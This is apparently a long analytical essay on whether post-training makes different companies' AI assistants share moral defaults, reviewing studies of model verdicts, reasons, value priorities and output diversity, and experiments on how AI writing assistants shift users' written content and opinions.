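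For moral questions, the most important assumption is that a single score works for everyone. The reward model treats a 60:40 split among raters as a sign that A is slightly better. But perhaps they split because some think like Ruth and others like Owen, and neither answer is better for all of them. Dhingra notes that averaging over people's different preferences produces models that don't differentiate between users. A reward model that took each user's values into account could favour A for one user and B for another, but only if they had stated their values.

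Narrowing makes a single model repetitive, but it makes two companies' models alike only if their raters lean the same way. If one company's raters prefer A 60% of the time and another's prefer it 55% of the time, both assistants will nearly always give A. But if the second company's raters prefer A only 48% of the time, its assistant will usually give B, and a 12-point difference between the raters becomes a 67-point difference between the models. Strong post-training can therefore make companies' models less alike as easily as more alike. In practice they seem mostly to become more alike, as the 2025 "Artificial Hivemind" study, which Dhingra cites, reported for open-ended questions.

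### What post-training removes

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, call this narrowing "generative monoculture", meaning that a model's output is less varied than the human writing it probably learned from for the same task. To measure it, they chose an attribute and compared how much it varied in the two sets of text. For book reviews, the attribute was how favourable the review was, and the human reviews came from Goodreads. For computer code, the models used a narrower range of algorithms than human programmers had, which could leave many companies with the same security flaws.

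Those models are now old, and losing variety isn't bad if the lost algorithms were slow or wrong. Programmers can test for that, but nobody has an equivalent test for lost moral considerations, so it helps to know exactly which ones are lost.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured this for climate policy. They studied eight families of openly available models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and compared a small base model, a small post-trained model and a large post-trained model from each. Every model answered 64 wordings of a request to give, in one sentence, the best way to deal with climate change, and it answered each wording 50 times. The researchers sorted the solutions the models proposed into 48 topics.

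In every comparison, answers were most varied in the base models, less varied after post-training, and less varied still in the larger models. Post-training also made renewable energy come up far more often, and social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. For example, a small base version of Gemma called for transforming society, starting with treating climate change as a problem of justice, while its post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

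Peter and colleagues found that the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 44.7 times as high for large post-trained models as for small base ones. They describe this figure as how many times more likely the topic became, which overstates the change in probability. If a small base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, the large post-trained one would do so in about 92%, a big increase but far less than 45-fold. Some of the increase may come from the model's size rather than post-training.

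They then repeated the exercise for poverty and homelessness. The large post-trained models had about 27 times the base models' odds of mentioning universal basic income, and about 1/22 of their odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices. Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes in the climate results, but that interpretation fits these results less well, since a universal basic income would be a very large social reform. The direction in which the answers narrow seems to depend on the subject.

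This is the best evidence that post-training moves different companies' models in the same direction. But the statistical model gives each family its own starting level while assuming that post-training had the same effect on all eight, so its estimate is an average, and one family could have moved the other way. Asking for the single best solution in one sentence also makes a narrow answer more likely, and renewable energy may be a good answer. Peter and colleagues accept that some exclusions are desirable. Because "post-training" here covers everything a company did to the base model, the experiment can't show whether the raters, the written principles or the training examples were responsible.

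The researchers also tested four cheap, fast models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. These mostly showed the same pattern as the smaller models, sometimes more strongly, but they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more. So defaults can shift noticeably between model generations even while the overall range stays narrow.

Several companies' models left the same parts out of their lists of policies to consider. Such a list frames a question in the same way as a list of considerations about a parent, though none of these requests concerned a private moral choice like Helen's.

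### Raters and written principles

The calculation shows that models from different companies will share a default only if the companies' raters or principles tend to favor the same answers. Raters could plausibly do so if companies recruit similar people and give them similar guidelines, but there is little public evidence either way. The principles are easier to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs.

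Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules. Askell and colleagues define good values as genuine care combined with practical wisdom, and explicitly not as a fixed set of correct values. They want Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement skillfully. On hot-button political issues, they want it by default to give balanced information in neutral words and not volunteer its own opinion. They explain their distrust of narrow rules with an example close to Helen's case. A model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about that person.

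OpenAI relies more on rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 Model Spec, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two rules that bear on contested questions. The model should assume an objective point of view, and it should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the approach to contested questions has probably survived.

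The new Spec also addresses people who haven't worked out what they want. It says a model would undermine human agency if it privately decided what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help the user reflect. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can mention that they might regret it, but should leave the decision to them.

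OpenAI and Anthropic start from different ideas of what a model should be, and Mowshowitz thinks the gap between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. OpenAI removed sections that told its models to love humanity and be curious, a change it described as retiring style guidance. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the update partly by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which is close to Anthropic's view. On contested questions, both companies give their models much the same guidance, which is to present the main positions fairly and leave the choice to the user.

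This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither document settles what a model will say first about an 84-year-old who leaves the gas on. OpenAI ran into this problem when it compared how members of the public ranked answers with how its Spec would rank them, because it had to ask a model to apply the Spec. The company acknowledged that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", that the result would depend on which model did the ranking, and that this model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the text. If companies use AI judges to apply their principles during post-training, the judges' existing leanings will likewise affect the results wherever the principles are unclear. Two companies with quite different principles could then end up with similar defaults if their judges were trained on similar people's preferences.

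### Deciding what counts as contested

An even-handed model still has moral defaults, because it is even-handed only about questions that it, or the company behind it, treats as contested. No company wants its assistant to give both sides on whether slavery was wrong. In the United States of 1850, a balanced assistant would have given both sides, and abolitionists would have been right to object.

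The decision is less visible when the assistant treats a question as settled. Someone who asks for a chicken recipe will normally get one without a balanced account of the ethics of eating animals. Nearly all users want just the recipe and would find a lecture very annoying. But the assistant is still treating eating meat as an ordinary activity, while it might treat a question about banning meat as a controversy with two sides. Someone who thinks farming chickens is gravely wrong would see that difference as a moral position.

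OpenAI's attempt to measure political bias has the same problem. The company's stated goal is for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that OpenAI's paper never defines bias. The paper instead tests for particular behaviours: presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language, and covering contested topics from one side. These tests are sensible, but the last one requires a list of contested topics. A model could pass all three and still tell every family to put physical safety first, because few people consider that a political question.

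Balance affects the answer even when everyone agrees that a question is contested. Ruth believes she has a duty to care for her mother. An answer that presents duty, her mother's wishes and her own wellbeing as three reasonable priorities treats her duty as one preference among several, which she denies. OpenAI's new Model Spec raises a similar problem. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, under the value of care, models should follow relevant social and professional norms. A model therefore has to decide whether the relevant norms are those of Ruth's parish or those of her local social services.

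For a company with more than a billion users who disagree about morality, even-handedness is probably a better policy than promoting its own views. But if every company adopts that policy and handles about the same questions even-handedly, the choice of which questions to treat as contested becomes a shared default.

### Learning from other models

A company can save time and money by training its model on another model's answers. This is called distillation when a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. The imitating model can pick up the other's defaults along with its skills, since the answers reflect both.

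The earlier formula shows how persistent an inherited default could be. Suppose the first model gives answer A 98% of the time and a second company's model copies it exactly. The second company then does its own post-training with β = 0.1, using raters who prefer B by 60% to 40%. If the model had started evenly split between A and B, this training would make it give B 98% of the time. Because it starts with the copied preference for A, it ends up giving A and B about equally often. If the raters were evenly split, the training would leave the inherited default unchanged.

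AI-written text can also spread defaults without anyone intending it, because people post it online and companies then collect it for training. Sourati and colleagues report that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied in style, which they link to the use of AI. They also cite experiments in which training models on AI-written text reduced the variety of their output, and making word choice more random was not enough to restore it.

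These findings make the mechanism credible, but they mostly concern variety of expression. They don't show that moral leanings have passed from one company's assistant to another's, or how much of today's similarity the mechanism could explain. That would depend on how much each company trains on others' output and what it filters out.

### Imitation, and what keeps models different

MacAskill and Davidson expect some imitation between leading companies, and they give several reasons why early choices might last. People's expectations of AI come from the assistants they have already used, so a company whose assistant behaves very differently may disappoint its customers. Staff may resist changing what they have done before, and each generation of models helps develop the next. But MacAskill and Davidson also think several stable outcomes are possible. The public might expect assistants to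 have ethical commitments of their own, or might see them only as tools, and companies would then build what people expected.

This is an argument about what companies are likely to do, not a measurement. It also explains some defaults better than others. Customers notice an assistant's warmth and its refusals, so companies have a reason to copy a rival that gets these right. MacAskill and Davidson observe that the public hardly cares what an AI says about the foundations of ethics. A company has no commercial reason to copy a feature that nobody notices, such as the order of considerations in a list. Where such features match, the shared text and similar judges are better explanations.

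There is also direct evidence that companies' models differ morally. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe prominent and controversial people from recent history, in English and in Chinese, and compared the moral assessments in the descriptions. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in geopolitical conflicts, and Western models differed among themselves over inclusion and social inequality. Companies have replaced these models too, but the result fits the differences MacAskill and Davidson see between today's leading assistants.

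Full convergence is therefore unlikely, at least on questions that companies and governments care about. A company that wants its model to take a different position on inequality can choose its raters and principles accordingly, and even a small difference between raters can become a large one between models. But perhaps nobody at these companies has a view on whether a carer's exhaustion is a reason to stop providing care. On questions like that, no one is trying to make the models differ, so the common causes are most likely to make them alike.

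## How alike models are on moral questions

Two assistants that both advise Helen to move her mother into a care home agree on the verdict, but they may give different reasons, such as the danger of another fall or Helen's exhaustion. They may also differ in their value priorities, which no single answer would reveal. Across a thousand family dilemmas, one may usually put safety ahead of independence while the other does the reverse. Wording is also separate from verdict, since two answers can share whole phrases but recommend opposite things.

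Reasons and priorities matter most for a moral monoculture because a model supplies them when a user leaves a question open. There is fairly good evidence that models share reasons and priorities, but the evidence that they share verdicts is mixed, and the best-known result about wording is weaker than it first seemed.

### How much agreement to expect

Nearly every model will answer that it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog, and so will nearly every person. Such agreement isn't a sign of monoculture. To show that models are *too* alike, a researcher needs a baseline for how much independent judges would agree.

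*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) uses exam questions with known answers to show how much depends on the choice of baseline. A simple baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two models each get 80% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results should match 68% of the time.

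But suppose that 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has an even chance on the rest. Each still scores 80%. Their results match on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 80% of the total. The simple baseline would count 12 points of that as excess agreement, even though those points come only from the mix of easy and hard questions.

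Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of exam results, one covering 72 models and the other 451. When they adjusted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement that earlier researchers had found shrank, and some turned slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

This doesn't prove the sceptics right, because difficulty could be estimated only from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake for the same reason, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement became indistinguishable from noise, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when it is most complete. In the larger set of results, they concluded that some monoculture was real, because the models grouped by developer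 rather than by what they were good at.

Moral questions have no answer key, but how one-sided they are matters in much the same way as difficulty does for questions that have one. Agreement between models is informative when the question divides people. People are also a better baseline than other models because they haven't all been through similar training, but a researcher has to decide which people to ask.

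### Verdicts

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma came with judgments from an average of about 32 commenters. The researchers had one model rewrite all the posts so that models wouldn't recall the originals. They then asked ten models for as many judgments of each dilemma as the commenters had given, and compared the share of model and human judgments that called the behaviour acceptable.

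Models matched people well when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. When the commenters split almost evenly, the average gap between them and OpenAI's models rose to about 34 percentage points. If half the commenters found something acceptable, a gap of that size means the model called it acceptable either 84% or 16% of the time. The models usually chose "acceptable" in these cases.

Each model gave a narrower range of verdicts than the crowd, but different models could still have leaned in different directions. If half of them had defended the behaviour and half had condemned it, a mixed panel of models would have reproduced the human split. Russo and colleagues tried a mixed panel, and its gap on the evenly split dilemmas was still about 30 points, so most of the panel must have leaned the same way on most of them. The models are now old, and people who comment on that forum are hardly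 typical, but this is the most direct evidence that models agree on moral questions that divide people.

A legal study gives a less uniform result. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from six developers 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours it is reasonable to leave a 12-year-old at home alone. About 250 people answered the same questions. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range. For 22 of the questions, the researchers list how far a typical answer lay from the median. By that measure, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 questions, further apart on five, and equally spread on four.

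On some questions the models leaned in one direction but did not agree with each other. When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, models gave a median answer of 90 days and people gave a median of 10. A randomly chosen model answer exceeded a randomly chosen human one 94% of the time. Yet the models' answers typically differed from their median by 60 days, compared with eight days for people. Patel and colleagues also found that models favoured companies more than people did. For instance, models gave lower answers for the share of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features. Some of these answers may reflect knowledge of the law rather than a moral leaning. United States federal law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give the 24 hours' notice that nearly every model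 expected.

A tendency to favour whatever already exists seems to be more widely shared. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how Wynes, Shah and Milardović, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested six chatbots on policy trade-offs. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. The pause was a new proposal in half the prompts and an existing policy that the staffer might repeal in the rest. The researchers wrote 24 basic scenarios and ran each with trade-offs of every size from 1% to 100%, which gave 28,800 responses.

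The chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation in their answers came from differences between chatbots, so they seem to share this tendency to favor existing policies. But the researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

People favour the status quo too. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared them with models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. Unlike people, the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a shared preference for inaction extends to private life, it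 would favour leaving Helen's mother where she is, whatever the reasons on either side.

How alike models appear on politics depends on the kind of test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policy questions that 184 elected members of the National Council had also answered. All the models fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference in this test, although Buyl and colleagues had found ideological differences between Western and non-Western models. Leading models from 19 families agreed with each other slightly more than politicians of the same party did (92.3% versus 88.6%). Both percentages look high because Barmettler's measure of agreement squares the differences between answers. They correspond to typical gaps of roughly 28 and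 34 points on a scale where "no" is 0 and "yes" is 100.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Gemini nearly always refused. The votes of the other eight mostly matched those of centre and centre-right parties best, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and the French model Mistral on only eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals alike. None of the other six differed significantly from an even split between yes and no. GPT-5.4 voted with the actual result in all but one of the referendums, though it may already have known some of the results. If all chatbots preferred existing arrangements as strongly as the Waterloo experiment suggests, more of these models would probably have rejected almost every proposal,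 as Grok did.

### Reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that leading models agree with one another more than people do, and that the difference is generally larger for reasons than for verdicts. The study used 500 short moral cases from an existing test called ETHICS. Three human annotators from a pool of five judged each case, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models. For 300 of the cases, annotators and models also picked their reasons from fixed lists. The main list had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing gratitude.

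When judges could pick several principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both picked by the number either picked. If one judge picks harm and disrespect and the other picks harm and a broken promise, the overlap is one third.

| Average agreement or overlap | Among the three leading models | Among human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.912 | 0.881 |
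| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.687 | 0.420 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.478 | 0.265 |
| Main objection to an excuse | 0.767 | 0.632 |
| Reason in cases of desert and fairness | 0.760 | 0.727 |

Models from three rival companies varied about as much as three human annotators in their verdicts, but much less in their principles. The models also explained their verdicts differently from the annotators. In one case, a driver who ought to pay at a toll booth offers the excuse that the car is stolen. Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

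Machidon and colleagues found the same difference across the cases about duties. Annotators most often objected that an excuse was irrelevant, while the models most often objected that it was morally wrong. When annotators named a principle in these cases, it was most often keeping promises. The models named that principle far less often, and named harm, respect and justice more often. Ruth's belief that she owes her mother care in return for the care she received resembles a promise in some ways. A model with these habits could support her decision but explain it by the harm her mother might suffer in a home, which isn't why Ruth made it.

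The models may have overlapped more than the human annotators partly because they are more consistent. People filling in hundreds of forms get tired and make mistakes. The five annotators were also a small sample of humanity, with a broadly Central European background. But consistency can't explain why the models shifted together towards some principles and away from others. The four open models overlapped less with each other than the three leading models did, even though all four belonged to or derived from Google's Gemma family.

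Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowing in free text. They used software to extract the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their Reddit verdicts, then sorted these values into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models relied on ordinary values but mentioned the rest far less often than people did. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

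Any one commenter may also use only a few values, and much of the human variety comes from differences between commenters. Comparing one model with many people is still relevant if the model is answering questions that many different friends and relatives would otherwise have answered. The narrowing isn't fixed, since Russo and colleagues widened the range of values with a prompting method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling.

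### Value priorities

For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit on careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, two models wrote possible actions to express each of the ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions.

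Five American and five Chinese models chose among the options. Each model's profile showed how often it chose each of ten values. The correlation between the profiles was 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models, where 1 means that two profiles rise and fall exactly together. It ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

The correlation compares summaries of the models' choices, so it doesn't show that they gave the same advice 99% of the time. Two advisers can have identical summaries and still disagree on most questions. Suppose every question offers the same four values, and each adviser picks one independently at random, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Over thousands of questions, their summaries will be almost identical, but they will have only a 30% chance of agreeing on any single question (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01).

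The comparison with people is also uneven. Huang and colleagues recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed attention checks. Each person answered about 107 questions. Nine of the ten models answered all 15,000, in five different wordings, and Grok answered a tenth of them. Each question offered four of the ten values, so a given value came up in about 43 questions for a person and about 6,000 for a model that answered them all.

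A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two people have exactly the same priorities, choosing a value 25% of the time on average when it is on offer, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the ten values. With 43 chances, luck alone typically moves each measured rate by about 6.6 points. The expected correlation between these two identical people is then

*10² ÷ (10² + 6.6²) ≈ 0.70*

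For two models with those same priorities and 6,000 chances, random variation changes each rate by less than 0.6 points, and the expected correlation is above 0.99. People were also less consistent than this calculation assumes. When the researchers repeated a few questions with the options in a different order, participants gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time.

Random variation of that size is very unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so some participants did have opposed priorities, while no two models did. The difference between participants and models is still smaller than the published ranges suggest.

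Huang and colleagues also averaged the 47 people's profiles, and the result matched the models' average at 0.99. The models' priorities are therefore those of the typical participant. That makes them less alarming, but all ten models would still give the average person's priorities to someone whose own are far from average, as Ruth's may be.

The options may explain some of the match. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. She could insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, concentrate on the child's enjoyment of a bouncy castle, or remind him of family traditions. Proposing a meeting is sensible advice whatever your values. If the options written to express power or tradition are often the clumsy ones, models and people will both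 avoid them, and the profiles will reflect good sense as well as moral priorities.

The models were somewhat less alike when they described their own values. On a standard questionnaire, Gemini's profile had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models' profiles. What models said they valued also correlated only weakly with what they chose (0.32, compared with 0.41 for people).

Huang and colleagues then tested whether four of the models could act on a value they were given. When asked to pick the option that best expressed a value such as achievement, the models were correct 88.7% of the time on average. They were less accurate when they had to answer in the role of a person who strongly held that value. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and take it as a sign that prompting can't reliably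 change a model's values.

The experiment supports a more hopeful reading at least as well. When playing the role, the models chose the assigned value in most cases, so their near-identical profiles describe what they do when nobody has told them what to value. A small drop may also mean that a model played the role well, since a man who cares deeply about tradition could still think that a calm meeting is the best way to settle a quarrel about a bouncy castle.

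*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also found a shared order of priorities. The researchers gave 5,728 real two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one dilemma, a woman is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in her small town, and the researchers labelled the options "fulfilment" and "stability". They grouped more than 2,000 such labels into four broad values. In every forum, all three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

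This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, in which benevolence was among the models' top values. Both can be true, because models may rank benevolence above power and tradition but below personal growth. This study, though, compared the models' answers with an even balance between values, not with what people would have chosen. Someone who asks strangers whether to leave a small town may already half want to go. The study shows that three companies' models lean the same way, but not whether they lean further than a human adviser would.

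### Wording and ideas

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) popularized the claim that models from different companies write alike. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto for a self-help page. Software then converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. On this measure, different models' answers to the same request were 71% to 82% similar on average. DeepSeek and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two models produced an identical motto, but both came from Alibaba, so that example is weak evidence that models from different companies write alike.

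Whether 71% to 82% is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 10% to 20%. But any two answers about phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a motto, because they share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the original study's data to build a stricter baseline. It compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Even these pairs were about 70% similar.

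Jiang and colleagues had treated similarity above 80% as a sign of convergence, and pairs of answers to the same request still passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also acknowledges that unrelated answers are only a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also read the metaphors themselves. Of the 2,150 answers that 43 models gave when asked for a metaphor involving time, 90.2% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot survey, but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

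None of this was about morality, and it does no harm for models to share the river image. It is useful here mainly as a warning that a similarity score can't show whether two answers to Helen share a moral assumption or only the words "care home", "safety" and "your mother".

### Whether the range is widening

All these studies describe models at one point in time. The best evidence on change suggests that models are not becoming steadily more alike. It comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), by Wright, Masud and colleagues in a group led by the University of Copenhagen. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, asking about each in 200 ways. They then split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

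They then calculated the effective number of claims, a measure ecologists use for species. If *p* is the share of a model's output that goes to each distinct claim, the measure is

*exp(−Σ p ln p)*

A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4, while one that makes one of the claims 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time scores about 1.8, because rare claims add little to the score.

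By this measure, variety had risen substantially over the three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. Models offered more variety when they could draw on web pages, and smaller models offered more than large ones. But every system still offered less variety than the top 40 pages of an ordinary web search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts the shortfall at at least 18.7% even for GPT-5, the most varied of the 27.

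This is a good reason not to assume that models must keep getting narrower. It is weaker evidence about moral defaults, because Wright and colleagues counted claims about the world. A model could state twice as many facts about marriage as its predecessor and still give every unhappy couple the same advice. The trend is also about variety within each model's answers, and several models could each become more varied but still put the same few considerations first.

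## How far a model's default moves its users' moral views

Helen's assistant may put her mother's safety first, and Helen may take no notice. A default that many models share makes people more alike only if it affects the people who read it. It could change what they write, what they believe afterwards, or how widely views differ across a population. One can happen without the others. For example, someone can send a letter in an assistant's words without believing it, and a million people can change their minds without their views becoming more similar.

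Assistants clearly change what people write. They can also change what people believe, including about morality, although most experiments showing this used a model that researchers had deliberately slanted. Whether assistants narrow the range of people's views is much less certain, and the largest experiment with ordinary models found no narrowing.

### What people write

Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and they were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion (Waldron 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

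An ordinary assistant can have a similar effect. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it little or not at all to produce text. The rest relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher than among people without an assistant. This is consistent with the companies' policy of balance on contested questions carrying over into their users' essays. But people chose how much to rely on the model, and those with no firm opinion about money may have been more likely to let it write the essay.

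Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three companies' models revise them. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for these cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept the conclusion but wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason and contradicts the conclusion.

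A much larger study seems to contradict this. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and concluded that AI makes style more uniform but keeps the core content. They first tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. Writing complexity varied less in all three after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. The amount of AI-written text in a given month predicted later falls in variety for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news.

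Three models then polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT, which reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% across models and sets of texts. As a check on content, each rewrite was scored for similarity to its original, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A similarity score measures how far a text has shifted but not in which direction, so a thousand rewrites can each stay close to the original and still all shift in the same direction. The score may also barely change when a premise is reversed, because the student's sentence and Claude Haiku's version share most of their words. And a short story contains fewer claims to dispute than an essay on whether to allow self-driving cars. The evidence that style converges is strong, but the claim that content survives is safest for texts that don't argue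 for anything.

### What people believe afterwards

Jakesch later worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and others on two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. They registered their plans in advance, and *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

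In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words, all in favour of testing, that they could accept with a keypress. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. Everyone then gave an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure". People who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone.

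The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of it, in the abstract, to people working the assistant's views into their own essays. But about 30% of users never accepted a suggestion, and Dolan writes that they shifted too. Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which may mean only that the average still shifted when the researchers included them.

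In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some alone and others with a GPT-4 assistant that leaned left or right depending on the topic. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not move.

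Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of participants who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Dolan writes that most denied it had influenced them. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right afterwards. Neither approach changed the shift in views, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings help people resist misinformation.

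It is still unclear why the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci considers several ways that writing with an assistant could change people's opinions. They may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. None of these depends on trusting the assistant, so telling people not to trust it may not prevent the change.

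Warnings have worked better where a chatbot argues openly. In the experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of views on economic policy that most economists reject. It persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning helped. People can discount an argument once they know it comes from an opponent. But nobody would think to warn Helen that her assistant puts physical safety first, and political parties don't divide over that question.

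### Moral judgments two weeks later

People might hold their moral views more firmly than their views on political topics such as standardised testing and fracking. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong even if they do good overall. The other argued from utilitarian principles, by which an act is right or wrong depending on its total effect on wellbeing. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

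In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other half the harm would not be worth it, and both outlooks reject the act. A standard method then separates a person's two leanings:

*Utilitarian leaning = share of pointless harms rejected − share of useful harms rejected*

*Deontological leaning = share of useful harms rejected ÷ (1 − utilitarian leaning)*

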